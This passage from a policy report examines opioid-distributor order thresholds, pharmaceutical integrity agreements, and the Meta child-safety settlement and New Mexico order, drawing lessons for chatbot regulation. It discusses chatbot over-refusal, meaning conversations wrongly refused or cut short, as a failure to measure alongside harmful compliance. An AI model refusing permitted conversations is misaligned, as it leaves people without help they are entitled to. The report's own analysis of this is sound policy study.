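But buprenorphine was already hard to find before the settlement. Varisco and colleagues cite research showing that around half of community pharmacies don't stock it and one in five refuse to order it. Some pharmacists don't want customers with addictions, and others worry about low insurance payments or a visit from the DEA.

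Pharmacy companies that settled opioid claims also generally agreed to check prescriptions for red flags for about ten years, according to CRS, the research service of the US Congress. In October 2026 CVS agreed to pay $315 million to end a federal lawsuit that accused it of supplying huge amounts of opioids for profit, according to PBS News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026). That news gives pharmacists a reason to turn patients away, regardless of what the distributor does.

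The timing probably made matters worse. In December 2022, five months after the thresholds took effect, Congress abolished the special permission that doctors had needed to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction. Many more doctors could now prescribe it, but a threshold based on past orders leaves little room for new patients.

The settlement very likely made some legitimate prescriptions harder to fill. Cardinal told Swetlitz that the thresholds "have caused some supply challenges". Nobody outside the companies can say how large the effect is without their records of blocked orders from before and after July 2022. There is also no good public estimate of how many pills the thresholds have kept out of illegal use, so the harm can't be weighed against the benefit.

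### Everyone points to someone else

The Healthcare Distribution Alliance (2024), the distributors' trade group, rejected much of the criticism. It wrote that each drug family has its own threshold, so orders for drugs in one family don't use up the allowance for another. It added that distributors raise thresholds for pharmacies with a legitimate need, and that distributors had not reported an increase in requests for higher buprenorphine thresholds.

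The first point is probably true, but Jolley still lost every controlled drug after he hit the limit for one. The threshold covered only the lozenges, but the review that followed covered his whole pharmacy. The lack of requests is weaker evidence than it looks, because a pharmacist who orders too little because she fears a limit she can't see never has an order canceled and has no reason to ask for more.

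Pete Weinberger, a lawyer for the plaintiffs in the national opioid litigation, said the distributors had "updated and improved" their monitoring because of the settlement. The plaintiffs wanted this because the old systems had let far too much through, but his statement doesn't address the pharmacists' complaint.

In March 2024 the DEA and the federal health department asked distributors for more flexibility, telling them to examine their thresholds carefully so that patients could get buprenorphine "without undue delay". Two months later the American Medical Association and three other groups asked the government to announce that it would not enforce the reporting rules for approved buprenorphine products. Goddard (2024), a member of the public, sent both letters to California's pharmacy board. The settlement requires a distributor to block an excessive order, but his own email overstated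 this duty, claiming that the distributor must stop supplying all controlled substances after one such order.

A federal announcement would not have solved the problem, because the duty to use thresholds comes from a settlement with the states. DEA (2026) told the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) that federal law neither sets thresholds nor requires companies to have them, but the settlement does. NABP's *Report of the Task Force to Review Increasing Access to Medications* (2025) named the thresholds as a key barrier to treatment.

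The attorneys general could agree with the distributors to exempt buprenorphine, but according to *Role of pharmacists in medications for addiction treatment*, they had not revisited the terms to protect access to addiction medicines. The settlement's one provision on access requires distributors to consider access to medicines for addiction treatment when they add to its list of highly diverted drugs. This does little to protect access, because thresholds apply to every controlled substance, whether or not it is on that list.

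### Corporate integrity agreements

Drug manufacturers have a longer history with another kind of supervision, the corporate integrity agreement. If a company defrauds Medicare or Medicaid, for example by paying doctors to prescribe its drugs, the inspector general of the US health department can exclude it from federal health programs. Those programs would then stop paying for its medicines, which could ruin a large manufacturer. Under the agreement, the company accepts supervision, usually for five years, and the inspector general agrees not to exclude it.

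The company has to appoint a compliance officer, train its staff, run a complaints hotline and report probable violations. It also hires an independent review organization, often an accounting or consulting firm, to test its systems and transactions every year. If it misses a duty, it owes a fixed penalty, typically a few thousand dollars at most, for each day of delay, and a serious breach can still lead to exclusion.

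These integrity agreements have not reliably prevented repeat offenses. Pfizer signed one in 2004, when a subsidiary pleaded guilty over the marketing of the epilepsy drug Neurontin. In 2009 Pfizer paid $2.3 billion over its promotion of the painkiller Bextra and other drugs, some of it while the 2004 agreement was in force. A different subsidiary pleaded guilty this time, so Pfizer itself stayed in the federal programs. It also signed another integrity agreement.

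Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, is a worse example. It signed a five-year agreement in 2007, after an affiliated company pleaded guilty to misleading the public about the drug's risk of addiction. In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to new federal crimes, admitting that from 2007 to 2017 it had misled the DEA about its program to prevent diversion while marketing opioids to doctors it had good reason to suspect of diverting them.

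It's hard to know what these companies would have done without supervision, and investigators may look more closely at a company with a record. But the threat of exclusion is weak when patients depend on a company's medicines. The inspector general has excluded smaller businesses, such as the dental chain CSHM in 2014, whose patients could go to another dentist.

An AI developer with hundreds of millions of users would be in Pfizer's position. A judge could threaten to take its chatbot offline for a serious breach, but the company would know the judge was unlikely to do it. Small, early penalties, like the royalties Microsoft lost, would be a more convincing threat.

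### What carries over to AI

The distributors' experience is a good reason to measure over-refusal as well as harmful compliance. A chatbot's monitor should read a random sample of the conversations that the model refused or cut short, and ask people with relevant training how many it should have continued. This would be easier than reviewing refused pharmacy orders, because the developer usually has the whole conversation, while a distributor has only an order for tablets.

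Secrecy would be a problem for chatbots too. A developer has good reason not to publish a classifier's exact settings, since some users would look for ways around it. But the developer can still tell people that a safeguard stopped the conversation and give them a quick way to appeal. Pharmacists could see that an order had failed, but a fix could take weeks. The dispute over buprenorphine is also a reason to put a review date in the decree itself.

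The thresholds don't transfer well to chatbots. A distributor knows exactly how many tablets a pharmacy has bought and can compare that number with similar pharmacies' purchases, so the amount is at least some evidence of diversion. A chatbot has to infer what someone intends from what they write, and the number of times a person asks about overdoses is weak evidence of whether that person is at risk.

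A chatbot also has options that a distributor's computer lacks. It can ask why the person wants to know, answer the safe part of the question, or leave out the doses and continue the conversation. An order that allowed only "answer" or "refuse" would rule out these options. Suppose a decree required a developer to lock any account that mentioned suicide five times in a month. An auditor could check compliance quickly, but the rule would lock out many people who mentioned suicide because they were grieving for someone else.

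## How did the states' settlement with Meta turn child safety into numbers?

The states' 2026 settlement with Meta over Instagram and Facebook puts most of its limits in the text, whereas the opioid settlement let each distributor set its own limits and keep them secret. For example, teenagers get two hours a day unless a parent allows more, and an age check that Meta licenses from another company may mistake at most 3 percent of 13-to-15-year-olds for adults.

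Florida demanded that OpenAI let in no minors. The Meta settlement instead allows an age check to make some mistakes and sets a maximum only for mistakes in one direction.

### The judge approves the deal in a day

The states sued Meta in October 2023, accusing it of designing its apps to hook young people, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 in violation of federal privacy law. The trial on the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began on August 18, 2026. It was supposed to last through October (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*), but the two sides settled in the second week.

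They filed a proposed consent judgment of about 130 pages on August 26. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she had received it at 6 a.m., and entered it later that day. According to the Daily Journal, she worried that teenagers would get around the new controls, and asked what would happen to those whose parents couldn't or wouldn't supervise their accounts. But she called the settlement "an excellent way to resolve these issues" and would not prolong the case "for a tweak".

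Her approval is little evidence that the numbers are right. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026) states that the test for a consent judgment is whether it is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law and public policy. The numbers came from the parties, who had negotiated for more than two years.

MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reports that the federal judgment covers 27 states. Other states that joined the deal need their own judgments before Meta starts paying them. Meta denies the allegations. It will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years, according to PPC Land's (2026) calculation from the settlement's exhibits. The $18 billion figure in many news stories apparently includes a separate agreement with Texas.

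The settlement took effect on August 27, 2026. Meta has until late December to add the first new features and until August 2027 to have its age checks in place, so there are no results to judge yet.

### How often an age check may be wrong

Most of the settlement's protections apply only to users whom Meta classifies as teenagers. A date of birth typed into a form is poor evidence, so Meta must check the age of every user in the participating states by other means. It can license a method from another company, such as a system that estimates age from a photo of the user's face, or build its own. The settlement limits the share of real teenagers that each method may classify as 18 or older:

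| Method | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed, within one year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own, within one year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own, within two years | 5% | 10% |

The looser limits for older teenagers make sense because a 17-year-old looks and behaves much like an 18-year-old. The limits are also looser for Meta's own methods, at least at first, presumably because Meta still has to develop them.

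An accredited outside company must test each method every year on data the method was not trained on, because a classifier can do well on the faces it was trained on and badly on new ones. The results must also show how well the method works for people of different ages, races and genders and for people with disabilities. If a method uses photos, the testers must vary the lighting and the pose. The certification must refer to a recognized standard, such as ISO 27566, the international standard for age checks.

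If Meta licenses a certified method, it has to meet stricter limits, but it is presumed to comply with the settlement as long as it uses the method as the vendor specifies, does not undermine it, and gives the testers complete information. Meta can instead use its own method under looser limits, but it then loses this presumption and has to monitor the method continuously.

The presumption makes disputes much cheaper to resolve, since a judge can look at a certificate instead of hearing experts argue about machine learning. But the presumption depends on a controlled test with volunteers whose ages are known. Teenagers who want to stay on Instagram at 1 a.m. will try harder than volunteers to look older. If a certified method fails on them, the states would have to overcome the presumption before holding Meta responsible.

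The settlement deals with some of this by limiting retries. For each method a user can choose, such as a face scan, Meta must allow no more than three attempts in 24 hours, four in a month and six in two years. Retries matter because even a small error rate adds up. If a 16-year-old has a 10 percent chance of passing as an adult on each independent attempt, the chance of passing at least once in six is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. At 3 percent per attempt, it is 17 percent. The real chances are probably lower, because a scan that classifies someone's face correctly once will tend to do so again. Even so, a test that gave each volunteer one attempt would underestimate how many teenagers eventually get through.

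If Meta hasn't assessed a new user's age within 14 days, it must treat that person as a teenager, whatever age they gave. It must do the same with anyone who refuses an additional check.

### No limit for misjudged adults

All of these percentages concern teenagers whom Meta mistakes for adults. The settlement sets no maximum for adults whom Meta mistakes for teenagers, though they can appeal and are covered by a best-efforts clause.

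The omission matters because a classifier that makes fewer mistakes of one kind usually makes more of the other. Imagine one that gives every user a score, with higher scores for people who seem older. Teenagers average 0 and adults average 2, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The company picks a cutoff *c* and treats everyone above it as an adult. Writing Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*,

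teenagers judged to be adults = 1 − Φ(*c*)

adults judged to be teenagers = Φ(*c* − 2)

A limit on the first error determines the lowest cutoff the company can use, and the cutoff determines the second error. For the percentages that appear in the settlement, this invented classifier gives:

| Teenagers judged to be adults | Cutoff | Adults judged to be teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.08 | 18% |
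| 10% | 1.28 | 24% |
| 7% | 1.48 | 30% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 36% |
| 3% | 1.88 | 45% |

Cutting the error rate for teenagers from 10 percent to 3 percent nearly doubles the error rate for adults. On a service with 1,000 teenagers and 10,000 adults, the stricter cutoff would correctly identify 70 more teenagers and misjudge about 2,160 more adults, or roughly 31 adults for each additional teenager.

A better classifier eases this tradeoff. If adults averaged 3 instead of 2, a 3 percent error for teenagers would mean misjudging only 13 percent of adults. Real systems also classify most adults more accurately than this example suggests, because a 50-year-old is easy to tell from a teenager. Most errors would probably involve users in their late teens and early twenties.

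Meta could meet all three rows of the settlement's limits perfectly by treating every user as a teenager. It doesn't want to, because adults locked out after two hours see fewer ads. That lost revenue is the best argument for leaving out a second limit, on adults mistaken for teenagers. But Meta loses little if adults can quickly correct the mistake by uploading an identity document. Adults then have to hand over a document that some don't have and others have good reasons not to give to Meta.

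The opioid settlement left a similar gap, but this one would have been easier to close, because the company that tests an age check on teenagers could also test it on adults and report both error rates.

### Two hours a day, with exceptions

The time limits are simpler, because a phone can measure minutes much more reliably than age. By default, a teenager gets two hours a day across all the Meta apps the settlement covers, and the count resets at midnight. The apps are also closed to teenagers from midnight to 6 a.m. A teenager can choose stricter limits but needs a parent's approval for looser ones, and the parent must choose whether the change lasts a day, a week, 30 days or until further notice.

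Messages don't count toward the two hours, and neither do videos of at least 22 minutes, about the length of a half-hour TV episode without the ads. To stop people from exploiting the video exception, the settlement doesn't apply it to compilations of short clips or videos padded with silence or a still image. When the time runs out, Meta may show a neutral screen noting that other parts of the app are still available, but it can't suggest that the teenager open messages, watch a long video or switch to another Meta app.

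Teenagers with several accounts get one two-hour allowance for all of them. Meta must look for accounts that share a device, phone number or email address, and improve the models it uses to find them. These models could also mistake two sisters who share a tablet for one person and give them a single allowance to share. The settlement apparently sets no maximum rate for such errors.

Anyone with a teenager's account and a clock can check most of these terms. The settlement requires these features, but nobody has to show that they make teenagers happier or help them sleep. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram, for example, may switch to TikTok.

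### Terms that depend on Meta's competitors

In its own defense, Meta makes the same point in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), arguing that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another" and calling on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits. The settlement deals with such moves by making some of its terms depend on what competitors do.

| | From the start | If competitors adopt equivalent limits |
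|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Meta's apps | One hour per app, two hours in total |
| Apps closed | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long it lasts | Five years | Up to the end of the ten-year term |

The stricter limits apply only once Snap, TikTok and YouTube have all adopted equivalent ones. Each can do so by signing a binding agreement with the state, by becoming subject to a law that requires the limits, or by adopting them voluntarily and having an independent auditor certify that it complies. Each must also accept age checks at least as strict as Meta's, with at least five years of outside audits.

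About $5 billion of Meta's payments also depends on the competitors. A state gets this money only if the three companies adopt the limits and any of them with annual profits above $10 billion owes the state at least as much as Meta's conditional payments. If these conditions are never met, Meta keeps the money.

This gives the states a large financial reason to sue YouTube and TikTok or to pass laws that bind them. Meta's motives are more mixed, because it would pay more and face stricter limits, but its biggest competitors for teenagers' time would face those limits too. Meta's public campaign suggests that it would accept this trade, or at least wants to appear willing to.

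Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the conditional payments would ever come due, because the other companies were not part of the case. The parties answered that several states were already suing those companies or working on legislation. Clay Calvert, a legal scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, told Scientific American that TikTok and YouTube "have every incentive to join in" rather than face lawsuits.

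Calvert may be too optimistic. A company that joins early accepts restrictions and possibly a huge payment, while one that waits may find that a competitor has already blocked the arrangement by refusing. If each of the three independently had a 70 percent chance of agreeing, all three would agree only about a third of the time. A state law is a more likely route because it could bind all of them at once.

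Texas Policy Research's *Meta Settlement Raises Texas Parental Rights Questions* raises the opposite concern, that the settlement could help Meta by making it harder for others to compete. The definition of a new competitor offers some protection, because a new app counts only if, for four months in a row, it has at least 5 million American teenagers as monthly users and they spend an average of at least 30 minutes a day on it. A start-up could grow quite large before it affected the arrangement. But if a state wrote the same age checks into a law without that threshold, small companies would have to pay for testing and certification that Meta can easily afford.

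An adoption-dependent term would partly answer OpenAI's complaint that Florida and California want rules for "not just one company". A developer could accept basic safeguards immediately and stricter ones when its main competitors accept them too. The basic safeguards have to be worth having on their own, because the stricter ones may never take effect.

### When a written explanation counts as compliance

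Other parts of the settlement come closer to process duties, though they look like requirements for a result. Meta must interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use. It must also give the independent auditor data on how the interruptions perform, including separate figures for the heaviest users.

If the interruptions don't work well, Meta decides whether to redesign them. Under the settlement, Meta is presumed to comply if it has carried out a documented assessment, considered changes, and either made them or written down why it didn't. Meta could learn that nearly every teenager dismisses the interruption within a second, explain in writing why it prefers the current design, and still be presumed to comply. This is better than Facebook's 2012 privacy program in one way, since someone has to measure how the feature performs,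 but Meta doesn't have to improve the feature if the results are poor.

The terms on children under 13 come closer to setting a real target. Within a year, Meta must build and test a prototype model that detects these children's accounts. It then sets its own target for how many of those accounts it will find and remove in the second year, and the auditor tells the states whether the target is reasonable. If Meta misses the target, it must explain why in writing and describe how it will change the model.

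The numbers in Meta's housing-ad settlement were also set after the engineers had built something, but the Justice Department had to agree to them. Under the states' settlement, Meta chooses the target, and missing it leads to a plan to improve.

Counting removals is also a questionable way to measure success. If Meta gets better at keeping children under 13 from signing up, it will find fewer accounts to remove and could miss its target. It could also hit the target by removing the wrong accounts. When someone reports a user as under 13 and nothing the user has posted indicates an age, Meta must generally presume the report is right, so a 14-year-old whose posts don't indicate her age could lose her account. The share of removed accounts that belonged to children under 13 would be a useful second figure.

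### What the auditor can do

The auditor sees a lot of information that users can't. Besides the data on interruptions, it receives yearly figures on how well Meta links accounts that belong to the same person, and it checks how Meta counts the under-13 accounts it removes. Meta must also use reliable age information that Apple and Google share through their operating systems and app stores. The auditor can recommend which of this information to trust, but Meta doesn't have to follow the advice.

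The auditor's recommendations are useful even though they aren't binding. If Meta rejects one and the problem gets worse, the rejection could help a state argue in court that Meta didn't try hard enough. Leaving them non-binding also keeps the auditor from designing the product, which is probably sensible, since an auditor who chose a feature would later have to judge whether it worked.

Much of the auditor's information comes from Meta, which weakens the audit. The age checks are the exception because an accredited company runs those tests itself, an arrangement similar to the Microsoft committee's. For the interruptions and the linked accounts, the auditor is more like Facebook's old privacy assessor.

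### Does the settlement cover Meta's chatbots?

Meta also makes AI chatbots that teenagers can talk to. The settlement's terms on age, time, feeds and filters include no rule about what a chatbot may say to a teenager, when it must end a conversation or how it should respond to talk of suicide. The states filed their case before families began suing chatbot companies over suicides.

The settlement's definition of new competitors excludes products whose main function is AI chat, as well as messaging apps, video games, virtual reality and video editors. This exclusion decides which other companies can affect the stricter limits. It doesn't exempt Meta's own products from anything, but a chatbot could take up hours of teenagers' time every day without counting as a competitor. By Meta's reasoning about teenagers who move to another app, some will presumably move to chatbots.

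The time limits could indirectly affect a chatbot inside Instagram. Conversations with it would count toward the two hours if they are treated as ordinary use, but if they are treated as messaging, a teenager could continue them after the limit and through the night. A drafter today would want to specify which applies, because long conversations at 2 a.m. are what the families suing chatbot companies worry about most.

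The states may still be able to pursue Meta over its chatbots. The settlement preserves claims from investigations that Colorado's attorney general listed in a letter the day before the judge approved the settlement. The letter is not attached to the judgment, so outsiders can't tell whether it lists a chatbot investigation.

The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, argues that the practices in the case "have moved on since these cases were filed in 2023", and that AI systems now identify what appeals to a young person and adapt the message during use. Any case that takes three years will have this problem. Defining covered products to include new products with similar functions would have reduced it.

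### Too strict, too weak, or both

Civil-liberties groups think the settlement goes too far. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2026) that more choices for families were "beneficial", but that the deal would subject all users to "invasive age assurance" and limit all children's access regardless of their needs. The EFF, a digital-rights group, warns that the information Meta collects could leak, and that states could use it in criminal investigations, such as those into abortions.

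The settlement requires Meta to delete data collected only to check someone's age once it no longer needs it, and bars Meta from using data from children under 13 to target ads. These limits are useful, but they don't prevent a leak or a court order before the data is deleted. The EFF is also right that Meta has to check adults to find the teenagers. Methods that never send a photo or document to Meta would reduce the risk, and a maximum error rate for adults would reduce the number of people who have to prove their age.

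Others think the settlement is too lenient. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) objects that many terms repeat Meta's earlier promises and that the settlement doesn't address Meta's data practices. Meta had introduced special accounts for teenagers in 2024, but it can drop a voluntary safeguard more easily than one required by a consent judgment.

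EPIC also points out that teenagers must opt in to the feed without personalized recommendations. This is a stronger objection, because most people don't change default settings. Meta must offer the choice within 10 days of identifying a new teenage account and every 90 days after that, unless the teenager turns off the reminders, and it can't steer the teenager's decision. The states did get the default changed for like counts, which teenagers won't see unless a supervising parent agrees.

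The Center for Digital Democracy calculates that Meta will pay about $1.7 billion a year, or roughly ten days' profit, while keeping a business that earns more the longer people stay on its platforms. Florida's attorney general called the deal a "weak payoff attempt", according to Eastman (2026), in *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*. New Mexico's attorney general also considered it weaker than his state's separate case against Meta.

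Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, replies that settlements are compromises and rarely satisfy advocacy groups. The four states at trial had sought roughly $200 billion, but they might have won far less, and appeals could have delayed any changes to the apps for years. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, sees a broader achievement because the settlement speeds up protections that lawmakers "long sought but could not require".

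The two groups of critics disagree about almost everything, but a second error limit would partly address both complaints. Adults would get some protection from unnecessary checks. The states could also more easily tighten the limits for teenagers later, because they could see how much each change burdened everyone else.

### Clauses that could work for a language model

Several of these terms could be adapted for a chatbot:

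| Clause | How a chatbot order could use it | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum error rates by age group, with yearly outside tests | To decide who gets a minor's account | Add a maximum for adults judged to be minors |
| Presumption of compliance for a certified method | To avoid a trial over each mistaken age check | Drop the presumption if the method does much worse in actual use |
| Limits on repeated attempts | To stop minors from retrying a face scan until it passes | Count the error per person as well as per attempt |
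| Target set after a prototype exists | To limit harmful compliance and over-refusal | Let the other side approve the target, and attach a small penalty |
| Stricter terms once competitors adopt them | For expensive safeguards | Include other chatbots among the competitors |
| Nightly lockout | For minors' accounts | Keep a way to reach crisis help |
| Presumption of compliance after a documented review | For features that nobody yet knows how to measure | Require a change if the results stay poor |

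The age limits are the easiest part of the settlement to apply to chatbots. A chatbot developer could license the same certified methods, and the testing companies would already exist. The Raines' request for age checks could then include a numerical target, and Florida's ban on minors could become a duty to keep out, say, 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15.

The same approach would be much harder to apply to a classifier that looks for users at risk of suicide. A tester can check a volunteer's age against a birth certificate, but no document records whether someone who wrote "I can't do this anymore" was in danger or complaining about homework. Clinicians would have to read the conversations and judge the risk, and they would sometimes disagree. The parties could start with cases on which several clinicians agree and set limits for both missed warnings and false alarms. False alarms would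 need their own limit because few conversations involve any danger. If 1 in 1,000 does, and the classifier catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest, about 96 percent of the conversations it flags will be harmless.

The nightly lockout needs the most care, even though an engineer could build it in days. Meta's version lets teenagers send messages all night, so someone in trouble at 3 a.m. can still write to a friend. A chatbot that closed completely could cut off a teenager in the middle of a crisis. The order would have to let the chatbot finish a conversation about self-harm, or at least put the teenager in touch with a person before closing.

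## What did a judge order when Meta did not agree?

New Mexico did not join the states' settlement with Meta. It had sued the company on its own in December 2023, and on August 6, 2026, three weeks before the settlement, it won a litigated order from Judge Bryan Biedscheid. (The $25 billion privacy judgment against Meta, also from New Mexico, is a separate case with a different judge.)

His order includes a short passage about AI chatbots, an American counterpart to the European orders against Grok.

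### Two trials

The case began in 2023, when state investigators created a fake profile of a 13-year-old and adults soon flooded it with sexual images, messages and solicitations, according to Gioino (2026), in *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico*. New Mexico sued Meta under the state's consumer-protection law, for misleading the public about safety, and under public nuisance law.

A jury heard the consumer-protection claims in February and March 2026. Meta faced more than $2 billion in penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026). The jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the apps because nobody had properly warned them about the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. They chose 75,000 people and the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Juror Linda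 Payton told Newsday (2026) that the number was a compromise.

The jury could punish Meta but could not order changes to its apps. Biedscheid considered such changes in a second trial, held without a jury over three weeks in May.

### A factory and its pollution

Meta's lawyers compared the company to a factory that pollutes the air. They argued that a judge could order the factory to stop polluting and clean up the harm, but could not demolish it, stop it from making its product, or bill its owner for unrelated health problems. Biedscheid accepted the comparison but used it against Meta. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) treats the apps as the factory, posts and ads as the product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

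Meta replied that its services are private, and that a public nuisance must interfere with a right that belongs to everyone. The judge answered that the harm spreads to schools, hospitals and the police, just as smoke spreads from a factory.

In an internal Meta test from 2019, teenagers made up 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them. The evidence on mental health concerned social media in general. Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, estimated that 1 in 10 New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts testified that studies had not definitively shown that social media causes such harm, but Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive.

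Ward's estimate is limited because his analysis of the state's student survey could adjust only for factors the survey recorded, and it covered social media as a whole. It does not isolate Meta's share of the harm, and more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day than Instagram. Biedscheid answered that school staff had named Instagram as their biggest source of trouble, and that other companies' contributions did not excuse Meta's, but he took those contributions into account when he decided how much Meta should pay.

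At trial the state had asked for a $3.7 billion cleanup fund. An economist for Meta called this "a spending plan" and said $27 million would be enough (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Expert Says $27M Is Better Number For Abatement*). In June the state lowered its request to $953 million (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*).

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. He cut the state's 15-year plan to five years because a longer plan would pay for harm that does not exist yet, and he refused to fund new clinics. He also reduced the total to account for Meta's market share but did not show the arithmetic, so readers can't reconstruct the $567 million figure.

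Including the jury's penalty, Meta owes $942 million. That is roughly six days' profit, based on the 2025 total of about $60 billion reported by Ortutay and Yu (2026). The orders about the apps could matter more than the money.

### What the state wanted and what it got

Before the second trial, Meta threatened to withdraw Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp from New Mexico. It argued that many of the state's proposals were "hopelessly vague or ambiguous" and that others would force it to build separate apps for one state, according to MediaPost's *Meta Warns It May Exit New Mexico*. Attorney General Raúl Torrez called the threat a "PR stunt" and said Meta had redesigned its products for dictators to stay in their markets.

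When the trial ended, Biedscheid urged both sides to be pragmatic, News From The States reported. The state then changed some of its requests. Meta objected that the changes were unfair so late in the case, and the state replied that it had followed the judge's guidance, according to MLex's *New Mexico AG defends post-trial submission in social media harm case* (2026).

| The state's request | The judge's decision | His reason |
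|---|---|---|
| $3.7 billion fund, later $953 million | $567 million | Meta should pay only for current harm and its own share |
| A check that is 99% accurate at confirming users are 13 or older | Refused; Meta must carry out its own, weaker plan | Federal privacy law; strict checks at one company would send users elsewhere |
| Detect 99% of new child sexual abuse material | Improve detection by at least 5% in five years | None given for the figure |
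| Keep unconnected adults away from minors | Mostly granted | Recommended connections cause the most serious harm |
| End encrypted messaging for minors | Instagram must stay without it; Facebook may keep it | Few teenagers in the state use Facebook |
| No notifications at night or during school | Granted, with exceptions for messages and urgent alerts | Notifications have little to do with content |
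| 90 hours a month for minors | Granted | None given for the figure |
| No autoplay or infinite scroll | Refused | Competitors use them too; possible conflict with speech rights and federal law |
| Recommendations based on "integrity" instead of engagement | Refused | Too vague, and too much interference with the business |
| A child safety monitor paid by Meta | Refused for now | The monitor's task and standards were too vague |

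Meta proposed many of the measures the judge adopted, and some were already in place. The order can still be useful because it bars Meta from weakening these protections for five years without the state's written agreement or the court's permission.

### Why he would not order strict age checks

Biedscheid called age verification "the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents", but decided that he could not order much of it because of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). This 1998 law generally requires a service to get a parent's consent before it knowingly collects personal information from a child under 13. It is also the basis for the federal privacy rule that Florida's requests to OpenAI followed.

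The FTC's rule under COPPA defines collection broadly, to include both asking a child to submit personal data and passively tracking the child online. An age check usually has to do one or the other, so Meta could break the law just by asking a 12-year-old for a face scan or a document.

In early 2026 the FTC announced that, in some cases, it would not enforce COPPA against services that collect data to determine a user's age. This did not satisfy Biedscheid, because the announcement gives nobody any legal rights and the agency can reverse it, so a company that followed his order today could face an enforcement action later. He concluded that he could not make Meta ask children for personal data or track them, even to find out how old they are.

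COPPA causes a second problem for classifiers. To predict accurately who is 12, a model needs examples from 12-year-olds, and the law restricts Meta's use of their data.

The judge also had practical objections. Most 13-year-olds have no driver's license or credit history. The state proposed, among other things, that the youngest users get identification or go before a judge to have their age determined, which Biedscheid found unreasonable. Phone companies and app stores may know users' ages, but they were not parties to the case, so he could not order them to share anything.

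He therefore adopted a plan that Meta had written, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must:

- keep improving its age estimates, and try to build a model within two years that predicts which users are under 13
- look for posts and profiles in which users reveal a different age from the one they gave
- ask for proof of age when its systems predict that a user is under 13, and mark the account for deletion if none arrives within 30 days
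- create a portal where schools can report underage accounts
- let people appeal if it gets their age wrong

The third duty seems to conflict with the judge's own reading of COPPA. He held that he could not order Meta to request personal data from children, but then ordered it to request proof of age from users it believes are children. Perhaps he thought a parent could supply the proof, or that the law allows the request once Meta already suspects a user is a child, but he did not explain.

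Judge Biedscheid's reading of the law is also open to doubt. Torrez thinks the judge misapplied it, according to News From The States. Three weeks later, Meta agreed with the other states to check the age of every user, so Meta and those states evidently believe that such checks can be lawful. No judge had to decide that, because nobody in the settlement contested it. Biedscheid's caution is easier to defend for an order imposed on an unwilling company, which might otherwise have to choose between contempt of court and breaking federal law.

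COPPA also does not cover users who are 13 or older. Biedscheid thought people near 18 could easily prove their age, but he set no maximum error rate for them either. Such a term could have resembled the settlement's limits on how many 16- and 17-year-olds may pass as adults.

### Keeping adults away from teenagers

The rules on adult contact have much better support. In a 2020 chat, a Meta employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of improper connections between adults and minors. Biedscheid barred Meta from ever recommending a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it, and from letting such an adult message the minor. Adults can still search for a specific teenager by name, so that relatives can find each other.

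Teenagers' Instagram accounts must be private by default, and changing that setting requires a parent's approval or proof that the teenager is legally independent. Meta must disable all of an adult's accounts after the first time the adult sexually exploits a child. A person at Meta must review user reports of such exploitation within 48 hours.

Another term followed police testimony that about 75 percent of Meta's reports of suspected abuse in New Mexico required a warrant before officers could look at the contents, because no person at Meta had reviewed them first. The judge ordered human review of every report involving new abuse material. This order is workable because an officer can easily tell whether Meta is complying.

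The detection target is much harder to check. New abuse material means images not yet in the databases companies use to recognize known ones. According to thevergetoday, Meta argued that it could never prove a 99 percent detection rate, because it would first have to find all the material to know what share it had missed. This objection is strong because, although reviewers could estimate the total from a random sample, the sample might have to be very large. If 1 image in a million were new abuse material, they would have to look at about 100 million images to find 100 examples.

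Biedscheid dropped the 99 percent figure without discussing it, but his replacement has the same problem. Meta had 30 days to report its current "rates of detection", and the rate must be at least 5 percent better when the order ends. The order does not define the rate or explain how to measure it. If Meta started at 40 percent, a 5 percent improvement could mean 42 percent or 45. Meta also calculates its own starting rate, and a low one would make the target easier to reach.

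### Ninety hours, hidden likes and endless scrolling

The judge's order limits minors to a combined 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day. The limit would affect only heavy users. According to Meta's data, the top 1 percent of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spend at least 290 minutes a day there, or 145 hours in a 30-day month.

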